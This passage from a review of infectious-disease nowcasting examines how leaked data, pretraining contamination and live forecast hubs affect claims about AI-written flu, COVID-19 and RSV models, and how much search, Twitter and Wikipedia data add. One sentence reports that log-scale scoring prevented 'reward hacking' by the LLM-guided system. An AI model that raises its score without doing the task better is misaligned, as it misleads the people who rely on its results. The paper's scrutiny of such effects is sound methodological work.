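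Aygün and colleagues also report 14 other AI-written strategies that beat the ensemble. These results would be weak even without the leak, because they cover only three consecutive forecast dates in April 2025 and more than 30 strategies were tried. The model behind the 11% result wasn't among the 14, and the referee noted that the ensemble had beaten it in those weeks.

### The live test in 2025–26

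Google then tested a revised system by forecasting a season before it happened. According to Google Research (2026), it began submitting weekly flu forecasts for every state when CDC's contest opened in November 2025, and joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year. Its flu model is among the entries in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025).

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report that over the season their system wrote a variety of models for each disease and combined them into an ensemble that consistently matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles. In April, Google Research had reported that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician who runs those leaderboards, was a consultant on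 the project and is one of Martinson's coauthors. His dual role is less of a concern because the hubs publish the forecasts and other people can score them. The RSV evidence was harder to check in April because there was no public leaderboard for RSV and Google relied on its own analysis.

The live results don't contradict Bracher and Funk. Their re-analysis shows that ERA's 11% gain in 2024–25 came from the data it was given, not that ERA forecasts badly. Where revisions were negligible, ERA did as well as an ensemble of expert teams, a good result for an automated system, so it isn't surprising that an improved version could match or beat such ensembles a year later.

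The two tests also differ in their models and scoring. Google entered an ensemble of AI-written models in 2025–26, and ensembles tend to be more reliable than single models. The leaderboards scored forecasts on a logarithmic scale, whereas the earlier study used raw counts. Martinson and colleagues also found in retrospective tests that optimising on a log scale prevented "reward hacking", in which a system improves its score without doing the task better.

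Success in 2025–26 doesn't show that the 11% claim for 2024–25 was correct. The live study came out in May 2026, three months before the re-analysis, so it wasn't a response to it. The most direct way to check the claim would be to rerun the original system on 2024–25, using only the data available on each forecast date. Until someone does that, the live season is the better evidence, but it covers only one winter, and its results for the three diseases aren't independent because they came from the same hospitals and reporting system.

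### When the pretraining data include the test season

Using vintages doesn't fix the pretraining leak mentioned earlier. If a time-series model was pretrained on the test season's final figures, its January estimates may still reflect what happened in February, even if the modeller gives it perfectly preserved January vintages.

Aygün and colleagues report that GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for general forecasting models, changed its definition of "zero-shot" forecasting on 25 August 2025 because test data had leaked widely into pretrained models. Zero-shot forecasting means predicting a series without having trained on it. The benchmark covers many subjects, so this doesn't show how much leakage has inflated results for disease forecasts. But public health figures are easy to download and are likely to end up in pretraining data.

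A language model can leak information about a held-out season into a test, because its training data may include news stories, CDC summaries and research papers about that winter. If those texts described the winter as unusually severe, the model might write a forecasting program that allows for a higher peak, even if it couldn't reproduce the weekly figures. A system that searches the web for research ideas, as ERA can, might also find articles written after the season ended.

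Older and newer language models are hard to compare because their training text may cover different periods. Aygün and colleagues tested five models inside ERA on a flu forecasting task. The average error was 93.07 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.70 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reduction of 22%. The newer model may simply write better programs. But if its training text covers the flu season used for scoring and the older model's doesn't, some of the improvement could come from that. These were also validation scores, which ERA had been trying to improve, so they are probably too optimistic for both models.

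A past season counts as unseen only if the model's training data end before the season starts and the model can't access later web pages. If the training data end in June 2025, the 2025–26 season is a fair test, but 2024–25 isn't. If a model has already been run on seasons before and after its cut-off date, the modeller can compare its lead over the baseline in the two periods. A sudden drop after the cut-off would be suspicious, though a single unusual winter could also cause one.

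### What a prospective test fixes and what it costs

In a prospective test, the modeller records each estimate before anyone knows the true value. Forecast hubs make this fairly easy by setting a target, a weekly deadline and a common format, then scoring all the entries once the official figures arrive.

Testing a nowcast live, during the season, prevents several leaks of future information. The model can only use preliminary figures, because the final ones don't exist yet. Search data can't be scaled to a future peak, a language model can't have been trained on future news, and the modeller doesn't know how the season will turn out. A live test also includes practical failures that retrospective tests tend to leave out, such as an interrupted data feed or a missed deadline.

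Testing with only the data available at the time doesn't remove every choice that could affect the result. A modeller could still wait for the season to end before choosing which score to emphasise, or which version of the official figures to treat as final. Publishing the evaluation plan in advance prevents this. Wolffram and colleagues' German platform began running in real time in autumn 2024, with a preregistered evaluation plan.

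The main drawback is the time it takes. Google's flu model entered CDC's contest in November 2025, and CDC (2026) was still plotting the model's forecasts on 30 May, about six months later. Someone who finishes a nowcast in December 2026 has already missed the start of the winter, so their first complete season will end in spring 2028. Winning six seasons in a row, enough to pass the sign test described earlier, would take until 2033.

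Few teams will leave a model unchanged for that long. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, the flu model Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and first on average WIS in 2024–25. Its developers had revised it between the two seasons, and its relative WIS improved from 1.10 to 0.71. The revision may well have made the model better, but the newer version had been through only one season.

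Hubs can also change what they ask teams to predict. Teams in CDC's flu contest used to predict influenza-like illness (ILI) and now predict hospital admissions. Hines and colleagues found that statistical models generally did better than other types in the ILI seasons, but not consistently in the more recent admissions seasons.

AI makes the delay a bigger problem. Aygün and colleagues say ERA cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days, but a flu season still takes half a year, so nobody can run a live test of every program such a system writes. A sensible compromise is to compare candidates on past seasons using archived vintages, then enter the best one in a hub and leave it unchanged until spring. If the team thinks of an improvement in January, it can enter the new version under another name and keep the original running.

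## What new data streams have added in unseen seasons

Adding web search data has usually made flu nowcasts more accurate in weeks the models hadn't seen, even when the models already used recent official figures. The gain is large when the official figures are two weeks old or flu activity is unusual, but it can disappear in a mild winter when the figures are one week old. The evidence for tweets and Wikipedia visits is weaker, mainly because the best-known studies didn't compare their models with one that used only official figures.

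### Gains of 14% and 53% from the same data

Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, asked whether Google Flu Trends improved nowcasts based on past ILI figures. They used 194 weeks of US data, from January 2010 to September 2013, and assumed that the previous week's official figure was always available. They compared a baseline autoregressive model of national ILI with the same kind of model plus the current week's Flu Trends estimate.

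When both models were fitted to all 194 weeks, the one with Flu Trends data had a mean absolute error (MAE) 14.4% lower than the one without. The models were then tested on unseen weeks. For each week, both were refitted to only the previous 4, 8, 16 or 32 weeks and used to estimate the next one. Flu Trends data now reduced the MAE by between 16.0% and 52.7%. The larger gain on unseen weeks seems odd, because in-sample results are usually better.

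The median errors in the middle columns, given in percentage points, explain it. The last column gives the reduction in MAE, so it doesn't match them exactly.

| Weeks used for fitting | Without Flu Trends | With Flu Trends | Reduction in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 194 (in-sample) | 0.086 | 0.062 | 14.4% |
| Previous 32 | 0.095 | 0.067 | 16.0% |
| Previous 16 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 21.3% |
| Previous 4 | 0.137 | 0.082 | 52.7% |

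Both models were less accurate on unseen weeks, as expected. But the gain from adding searches is a ratio, so it grows whenever the baseline's error rises by a larger proportion than the other model's. Four weeks of data are hardly enough to work out how ILI depends on its own past, and the baseline's median error was 59% higher than in-sample. The model with Flu Trends also had search data to draw on, and its median error rose by only 32%.

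The largest gain, 52.7%, is mostly due to how poorly the baseline performs with four weeks of training data. The model with that gain was also the least accurate of the search models on unseen weeks. Anyone running a nowcast would choose the 32-week window, so its 16.0% gain is the more useful figure.

That 16.0% is still good evidence that searches helped, especially as the period includes the winter of 2012–13, when Flu Trends went badly wrong. Weekly refitting probably explains how searches could help despite those errors, because a model refitted in January can be corrected using December's data if Flu Trends is running too high. The test did not hold out whole seasons, so it provides little evidence about how a model that stays fixed from October to May would perform.

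Preis and Moat used ILI figures downloaded in December 2013, after CDC had revised them, rather than the figures available at the time of each nowcast. Both models therefore had better inputs than they would have had in real time. The baseline relies entirely on those inputs, so the revisions probably helped it more, and the real gain may have been somewhat larger than reported.

### Four seasons with and without searches

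Lampos and colleagues tested their combined models on four seasons, using the growing window described earlier. The table gives each season's MAE, in percentage points, for the official figures alone and for those figures combined with their best search model.

| Season | Figures 1 week old, no searches | 1 week old, with searches | 2 weeks old, no searches | 2 weeks old, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
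| 2009–10 | 0.314 | 0.123 | 0.605 | 0.163 |
| 2010–11 | 0.163 | 0.084 | 0.305 | 0.102 |
| 2011–12 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.124 |
| 2012–13 | 0.170 | 0.108 | 0.280 | 0.146 |
| All four | 0.187 | 0.105 | 0.336 | 0.135 |

Adding search data reduced the overall error by 44% when the official figures were one week old and by 60% when they were two weeks old. Without the 2009–10 pandemic season, the reductions were 32% and 49%. In 2011–12, a mild winter, week-old official figures were so accurate by themselves that adding search data increased the error by about 10%.

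Lampos and colleagues also trained the baseline only on data from 2008–09 onward, like the combined models, although it didn't need search estimates and could have used CDC figures back to 2004. It therefore had only one season of training data before it was tested on the pandemic. More training data would probably have narrowed the gap, particularly in 2009–10.

The gain also depends on the quality of the search model. When Lampos and colleagues combined week-old CDC figures with their rebuilt version of Google Flu Trends, the gain across the three ordinary seasons was only 7%, compared with 32% when they used their own model. During 21 weeks of large overestimates in 2011–12, one query about a different virus, "rsv", supplied about a quarter of the rebuilt model's signal.

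Their own model groups similar queries and learns a separate effect for each group. This made it more accurate, but it still relied on queries that only share flu's seasonal pattern. In eight weeks around the peak of 2012–13, the group containing queries about the "nba injury report" had the most influence on its search-only estimates (62%), followed by the group about flu (32%). The model did well that season, but an epidemic in May would have been a harder test.

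Their main article doesn't mention data vintages, so the same caution applies as for Preis and Moat. Here, revised figures could also have affected the weight the combined model learned for the search data.

### Smaller areas

Search data should in theory be most useful for states and cities, where official figures are harder to get. Kandula, Hsu and Shaman (2017), in *Subregional Nowcasts of Seasonal Influenza Using Search Trends*, tested this in all 50 US states over six seasons, from 2005–06 to 2010–11. CDC didn't publish ILI by state at the time but supplied the figures for the study.

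Their simplest nowcast gave every state its region's estimate, which came from an autoregressive model of the region's official figures. Adding regional search data with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, lowered the median RMSE across states and seasons by 8% but raised the median proportional error by 15%. Since proportional error gives more weight to weeks with little illness, the search data may have improved the estimates when flu was high and worsened them when it was low.

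Replacing the region's searches with the state's own brought no improvement. Google reports a search term as zero when too few people use it, and this happened so often in small states that Kandula and colleagues had to fill the gaps with regional values. However, when they kept the regional searches but trained the model on each state's own official ILI record, its median RMSE fell by another 13% and its proportional error by 30%.

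Search data may help more in places with small populations. When regional searches were added, the median RMSE fell by 12% in states with under 2 million people and rose by 4% in states with at least 7.5 million. But the proportional error rose in both groups, so the evidence is weak.

The test was also too favourable to searches. Kandula and colleagues used a Google tool to find the queries that best matched ILI from 2003–04 to 2014–15, a period that includes all six test seasons. They had only the final state figures, and say that archived versions would have allowed a more robust test. The gain was small and mixed even though the queries were chosen with knowledge of the test seasons, which suggests that searches truly added little for states, at least with this method.

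### Search studies from 2026

All of these results come from seasons that ended by 2013. People search differently now, and Google has changed its results pages many times, so these findings are best treated as evidence about that period only.

*Learning from pandemics* extends the record to 2019. It sorted 42 flu-related search terms into three groups by how they rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic, then used them to estimate laboratory-confirmed flu in later seasons. One group of nine terms, including "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment", gave the best results in four of six tests and tied with the full list in another. Its R² was between 0.90 and 0.97. The average R² for 1,000 random sets of nine terms from the same list ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 by season.

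The choice of search terms mattered: in five of the six tests, the chosen group beat over 90% of the random sets. But the study did not compare the searches with recent official flu figures, so a modeller can use the results to choose search terms but not to decide whether to use searches at all. Laboratory counts change slowly from week to week, so repeating last week's count could also produce a high R².

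The same method worked less well for COVID-19. The paper fitted 142 models, each to 12 weeks of data, and included the previous four weeks of cases, an approach taken from ARGO, the 2015 model that combines searches with past official figures. R² was above 0.6 for some divisions of the data and below zero for others, meaning that predicting the average would have been better. Searches about loss of smell became less useful after early 2022, as the virus and people's testing habits changed. The test weeks weren't fully held out either, because the paper used data from the whole period, March 2020 to May 2023, to group the COVID-19 search terms.

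The other study, *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026), ran live. It combined Google searches with official data to warn of outbreaks in all 50 states, covering ILI and hospital admissions for flu and RSV. From August 2024 through the 2024–25 season, the system detected 98% of outbreak onsets, about 5 weeks ahead on average, and 97% of peaks, about 2 weeks ahead. More than 82% of its warnings were correct.

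This was a live test, so it is stronger evidence than a retrospective one. The system also seems to have improved on predictions from seasonal patterns alone. Garrido-Garcia and colleagues estimate that past seasons alone leave 10 to 20 weeks of uncertainty about timing, and that the system cut this to between 2 and 6 weeks. The detection rates don't show how much the search data contributed, because the system also used official data. Measuring that would require running the same system without searches. The test also covered only one winter, and outbreaks in neighbouring states are far from independent.

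### Twitter in two different winters

*National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) reports a correlation of 0.93 between its Twitter estimates and CDC's ILI figures for 2012–13, compared with 0.75 for a simple count of tweets containing flu keywords. The estimates came from a system built before the season began, which used software trained on tweets from earlier seasons to separate people who said they had flu from people who were only talking about it.

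The filter reduced the effect of news coverage. Keyword counts jumped after a CDC press release in December 2012 and again in April, after a CDC press conference about bird flu in China, while the filtered count rose only slightly or not at all. In the 13 weeks when ILI changed most, the filtered count moved in the right direction 85% of the time and the keyword count 46%. New York City's health department ran a blind test on local data and found correlations of 0.88 for the filtered count and 0.72 for the keyword count.

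But the keyword count is an easy baseline to beat. Lampos and colleagues' model that used only official figures had a correlation of 0.97 in 2012–13 with week-old data and 0.92 with data two weeks old. The weeks aren't quite the same, but it seems a health department could have achieved about 0.93 without Twitter. The 0.93 doesn't show whether tweets would have improved on those official figures.

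Any curve with a winter peak will correlate with flu to some extent, so Broniatowski and colleagues took the week-to-week changes in both series, then the changes in those changes, which removes most of the seasonal rise and fall. The filtered tweets still had a correlation of 0.82 with ILI, which is better evidence that tweets followed the details of the epidemic than the original 0.93. But the keyword count had a correlation of 0.78 after the same adjustment, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

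Tweets had tracked flu much less closely the winter before. Mowery (2016), in *Twitter Influenza Surveillance*, compared tweets with laboratory-confirmed flu from 2011 to 2014. In 2011–12, flu peaked about three months later than in the next two seasons, but flu tweets rose in late 2011, when laboratories were finding hardly any flu, and formed a hump centred roughly on December, as in a normal year. Mowery estimates that about 40% of flu tweets over the three seasons came from people who had something other than flu.

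The two results are compatible. In 2012–13, ILI peaked in late December, when people expect flu, so a count that partly follows expectations would do well. In 2011–12, flu activity didn't match expectations. The official measures also differ. ILI includes other infections, so some of the mistaken tweets in Mowery's study could have been right about ILI. A filter that recognises sincere reports of illness can't detect when the writer's diagnosis is wrong.

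The correlation between flu tweets and confirmed flu was 0.72 over all three seasons, but 0.84 when 2011–12 was excluded. A researcher who had started collecting tweets a year later would have found only the higher correlation, with no warning that another season could lower it.

Mowery tried several corrections. In one, Mowery estimated the usual pattern of mistaken tweets from two seasons and subtracted it from the third. This removed false early rises in 2012–13 and 2013–14, but not the false season in 2011–12. In another, Mowery subtracted a background level of flu tweets, estimated by drawing a line from one summer to the next. A live system couldn't have used this correction in that form, because it requires tweets from the summer after the season.

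Neither Twitter study used recent official figures as an input or a baseline. Revisions to those figures therefore couldn't have leaked into the inputs, but neither study measured what Twitter adds to the official figures.

### How the Wikipedia studies tested their models

McIver and Brownstein (2014), in *Wikipedia Usage Estimates Prevalence of Influenza-Like Illness in the United States*, estimated ILI from visits to articles such as "Fever" and "Tamiflu". Over 294 weeks from December 2007 to August 2013, their estimates differed from CDC's figures by 0.27 percentage points on average, compared with 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

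That comparison isn't fair to Google. McIver and Brownstein fitted their main model, with 35 inputs, to the same 294 weeks on which they compared it with Google's estimates, many of which Google had published before the actual rates were known. Their inputs also included the month and the year, which are enough for a model to reflect that rates are usually high in January and were higher in 2009 than in 2008, even without page-view data.

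The article also reports that Wikipedia identified the peak week 17% more often than Flu Trends. That is a difference of one season, since Wikipedia identified it in three of six seasons and Flu Trends in two.

McIver and Brownstein did hold out some data. They used 2007 to 2010 to select inputs for a second model, then estimated ILI for 2011 to 2013 with a correlation of 0.985. This would be impressive, but their description leaves some doubt about what they held out. The effect of the year 2012 can't be estimated from data that stop in 2010, so they must either have dropped the year from the test or refitted the model to the later data. If they refitted it, they tested only the choice of articles on unseen seasons.

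Generous, Fairchild and colleagues (2014) held out no data in *Global disease monitoring and forecasting with Wikipedia*. They studied 14 combinations of disease and country, with about three years of data for each. For each combination, they used the same three years to pick the 10 Wikipedia articles whose page views correlated best with the official figures, fit a model to them and score it. They judged 8 of the 14 models successful, including one for US flu with an R² of 0.89.

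Some of these scores are hard to tell from chance. For tuberculosis in Norway, Generous and colleagues had 37 monthly figures, and their model's R² was 0.31. By the formula given earlier, 10 useless inputs would produce an average R² of 10/36, or 0.28, if the months were independent, and picking the best 10 from a longer list would raise it further. They did count this model as a failure, using their own judgement as well as R² because they had found R² insufficient.

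Wikipedia visit counts can also change for practical reasons that no statistical test would reveal in advance. In July 2013, the Thai article on dengue changed its title, and nearly all its recorded visits moved to the new name within a few days. In a model using only the old name, this would have looked like a collapse in interest in dengue. Combining the visits under both names raised the model's R² from 0.55 to 0.65.

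### Comparing the sources

The table puts the studies side by side. A percentage is the reduction in error from adding the new data.

| Study | New data | Seasons or weeks tested | Baseline | Gain | Data vintages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preis and Moat | Searches | 2010–2013, each week in turn | Official figures, 1 week old | 16% to 53% | No |
| Lampos and colleagues | Searches | Four whole seasons | Official figures, 1 or 2 weeks old | 44% or 60% | None mentioned |
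| Kandula and colleagues | Searches, by state | Six seasons | Regional official figures | 8% (RMSE), −15% (proportional error) | No |
| *Learning from pandemics* | Searches | Six later flu periods | Other sets of search terms | Not measured against official figures | No official inputs for flu |
| Garrido-Garcia and colleagues | Searches and official data | 2024–25, live | Past timing of outbreaks | Not separated by source | Live data |
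| Broniatowski and colleagues | Twitter | 2012–13 | Keyword count | Not measured against official figures | No official inputs |
| Mowery | Twitter | 2011–2014 | None | Not measured | No official inputs |
| McIver and Brownstein | Wikipedia | 2011–2013 | Google Flu Trends, in-sample only | Not measured against official figures | No official inputs |
| Generous and colleagues | Wikipedia | None held out | None | Not measured | No official inputs |

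Only the studies in the first three rows measure what a new data stream adds to official figures, and all three use search data. They don't show that searches are better than tweets or Wikipedia, because the studies in the other rows didn't make the same comparison.

Among those three, the national gains are much larger than the state ones. We would expect the reverse if searches helped most where official data are sparse. A likely reason is that search data are sparse in the same places.

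The value of search data depends most on the age of the official figures. Lampos and colleagues' best search-only model, which uses no recent official figures, had an average error of 0.23 points over the four seasons starting in 2009–10. That was worse than using official figures alone when they were one week old (0.19), but better when they were two weeks old (0.34). The order is the same without the pandemic season.

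Searches and tweets help less predictably when conditions change suddenly. The model with searches had its largest advantage in 2009–10, when the epidemic departed from its normal pattern and past figures were a poor guide. But searches and tweets can change suddenly for other reasons, as searches did in 2012–13, when Google Flu Trends failed. Adding recent CDC figures corrected the pandemic peak that Lampos and colleagues' search-only model had missed. The two kinds of data seem to work best together, because each can correct the other's errors.

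Wastewater data should have different weaknesses from search and social media data. Infected people shed virus into sewers whether or not they search, tweet or see a doctor, so news coverage can't inflate the signal directly. But the amount of virus in sewage per hospital admission can change as new variants spread or immunity builds up, so a formula fitted to last winter may be wrong. Collecting and testing samples also takes time.

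A close match between wastewater data and past admissions doesn't show that wastewater will improve a forecast that already uses recent admissions. Testing this requires comparing forecasts with and without wastewater data, as with search data, using only the versions of the admissions and wastewater data available when each forecast was made. Even if wastewater tracks infections well, it may well not improve forecasts on average, because recent admissions may already contain most of the same information.

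### When a small average gain is enough

An average over several seasons can hide the weeks in which a data stream is most useful. Suppose a nowcast has an error of 0.1 points in a normal week, with or without search data. In 4 weeks out of 150, the official figures don't arrive, and the error is 1.0 without search data and 0.25 with it. Search data then reduces the average error by 16%, from 0.124 to 0.104, entirely because of those four weeks. If the test seasons contained no interruption, the measured gain would be zero.

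Official data are sometimes interrupted, as CDC's were in autumn 2025. Lampos and colleagues found that projections from official figures alone became quite unreliable once the figures were three weeks old. When the model also used search data, its accuracy fell more slowly, and after four or five weeks it was about as accurate as a model using searches alone.

A modeller can test for this without a real interruption by hiding recent data. Dutch ILI figures were available in real time, but in *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*, Schneider, van Gool and colleagues (2020) hid the latest four weeks of them for each week of 2017–18. They estimated the hidden figures from Google searches, refitting the model every week. The average error for the current week was 1.4 consultations per 10,000 people, in a season that peaked at 17.

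The model put the start of the epidemic one week early, which is a good result given that its figures were a month old. It was less reliable around the peak, which it placed three weeks early, and its largest error was 6.4 per 10,000. The timing error was less serious than it sounds because the season had two peaks of almost the same height, six weeks apart.

Schneider and colleagues used preliminary official figures, which matches real use more closely than using final ones. But they started from the 25 searches that Google listed as most related to "griep", the Dutch word for flu. That list included "griep 2018", so Google must have compiled it after the test season had begun. The researchers removed terms containing a year, but acknowledge that they can't rule out some leakage from later data. The study provides reasonable evidence that searches could cover a month-long gap in official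 figures. But the researchers didn't compare the model with a simple baseline, such as the seasonal average or a projection from the month-old figures, so the study doesn't show how much better searches would be than the alternatives.

The evidence for new data streams is less encouraging in countries with little surveillance, although the argument for them is often strongest there because even a rough estimate might be better than none. Generous and colleagues' model failed for cholera in Haiti, even though there were up to 4,200 cases in a day. They suggest this was because few of the people affected had internet access, while readers elsewhere were following the outbreak in the news. Their Ebola model for Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo had an R² of 0.02. In *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which covers eight Latin American countries, Clemente, Lu and Santillana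 (2019) note that earlier systems such as Google Flu Trends had not delivered acceptable estimates in the region.

Poor official data create a second difficulty because a modeller needs them both to fit the nowcast and to test it. A search-based estimate for a country with no reliable flu record might be good, but nobody could check it. A stream that improves the nowcast little on average is therefore most worth keeping where several seasons of reliable figures exist but new ones sometimes arrive late. There, the modeller can hide the recent weeks of past seasons, measure the error with and without the stream, and decide whether the protection against late data justifies maintaining the stream.
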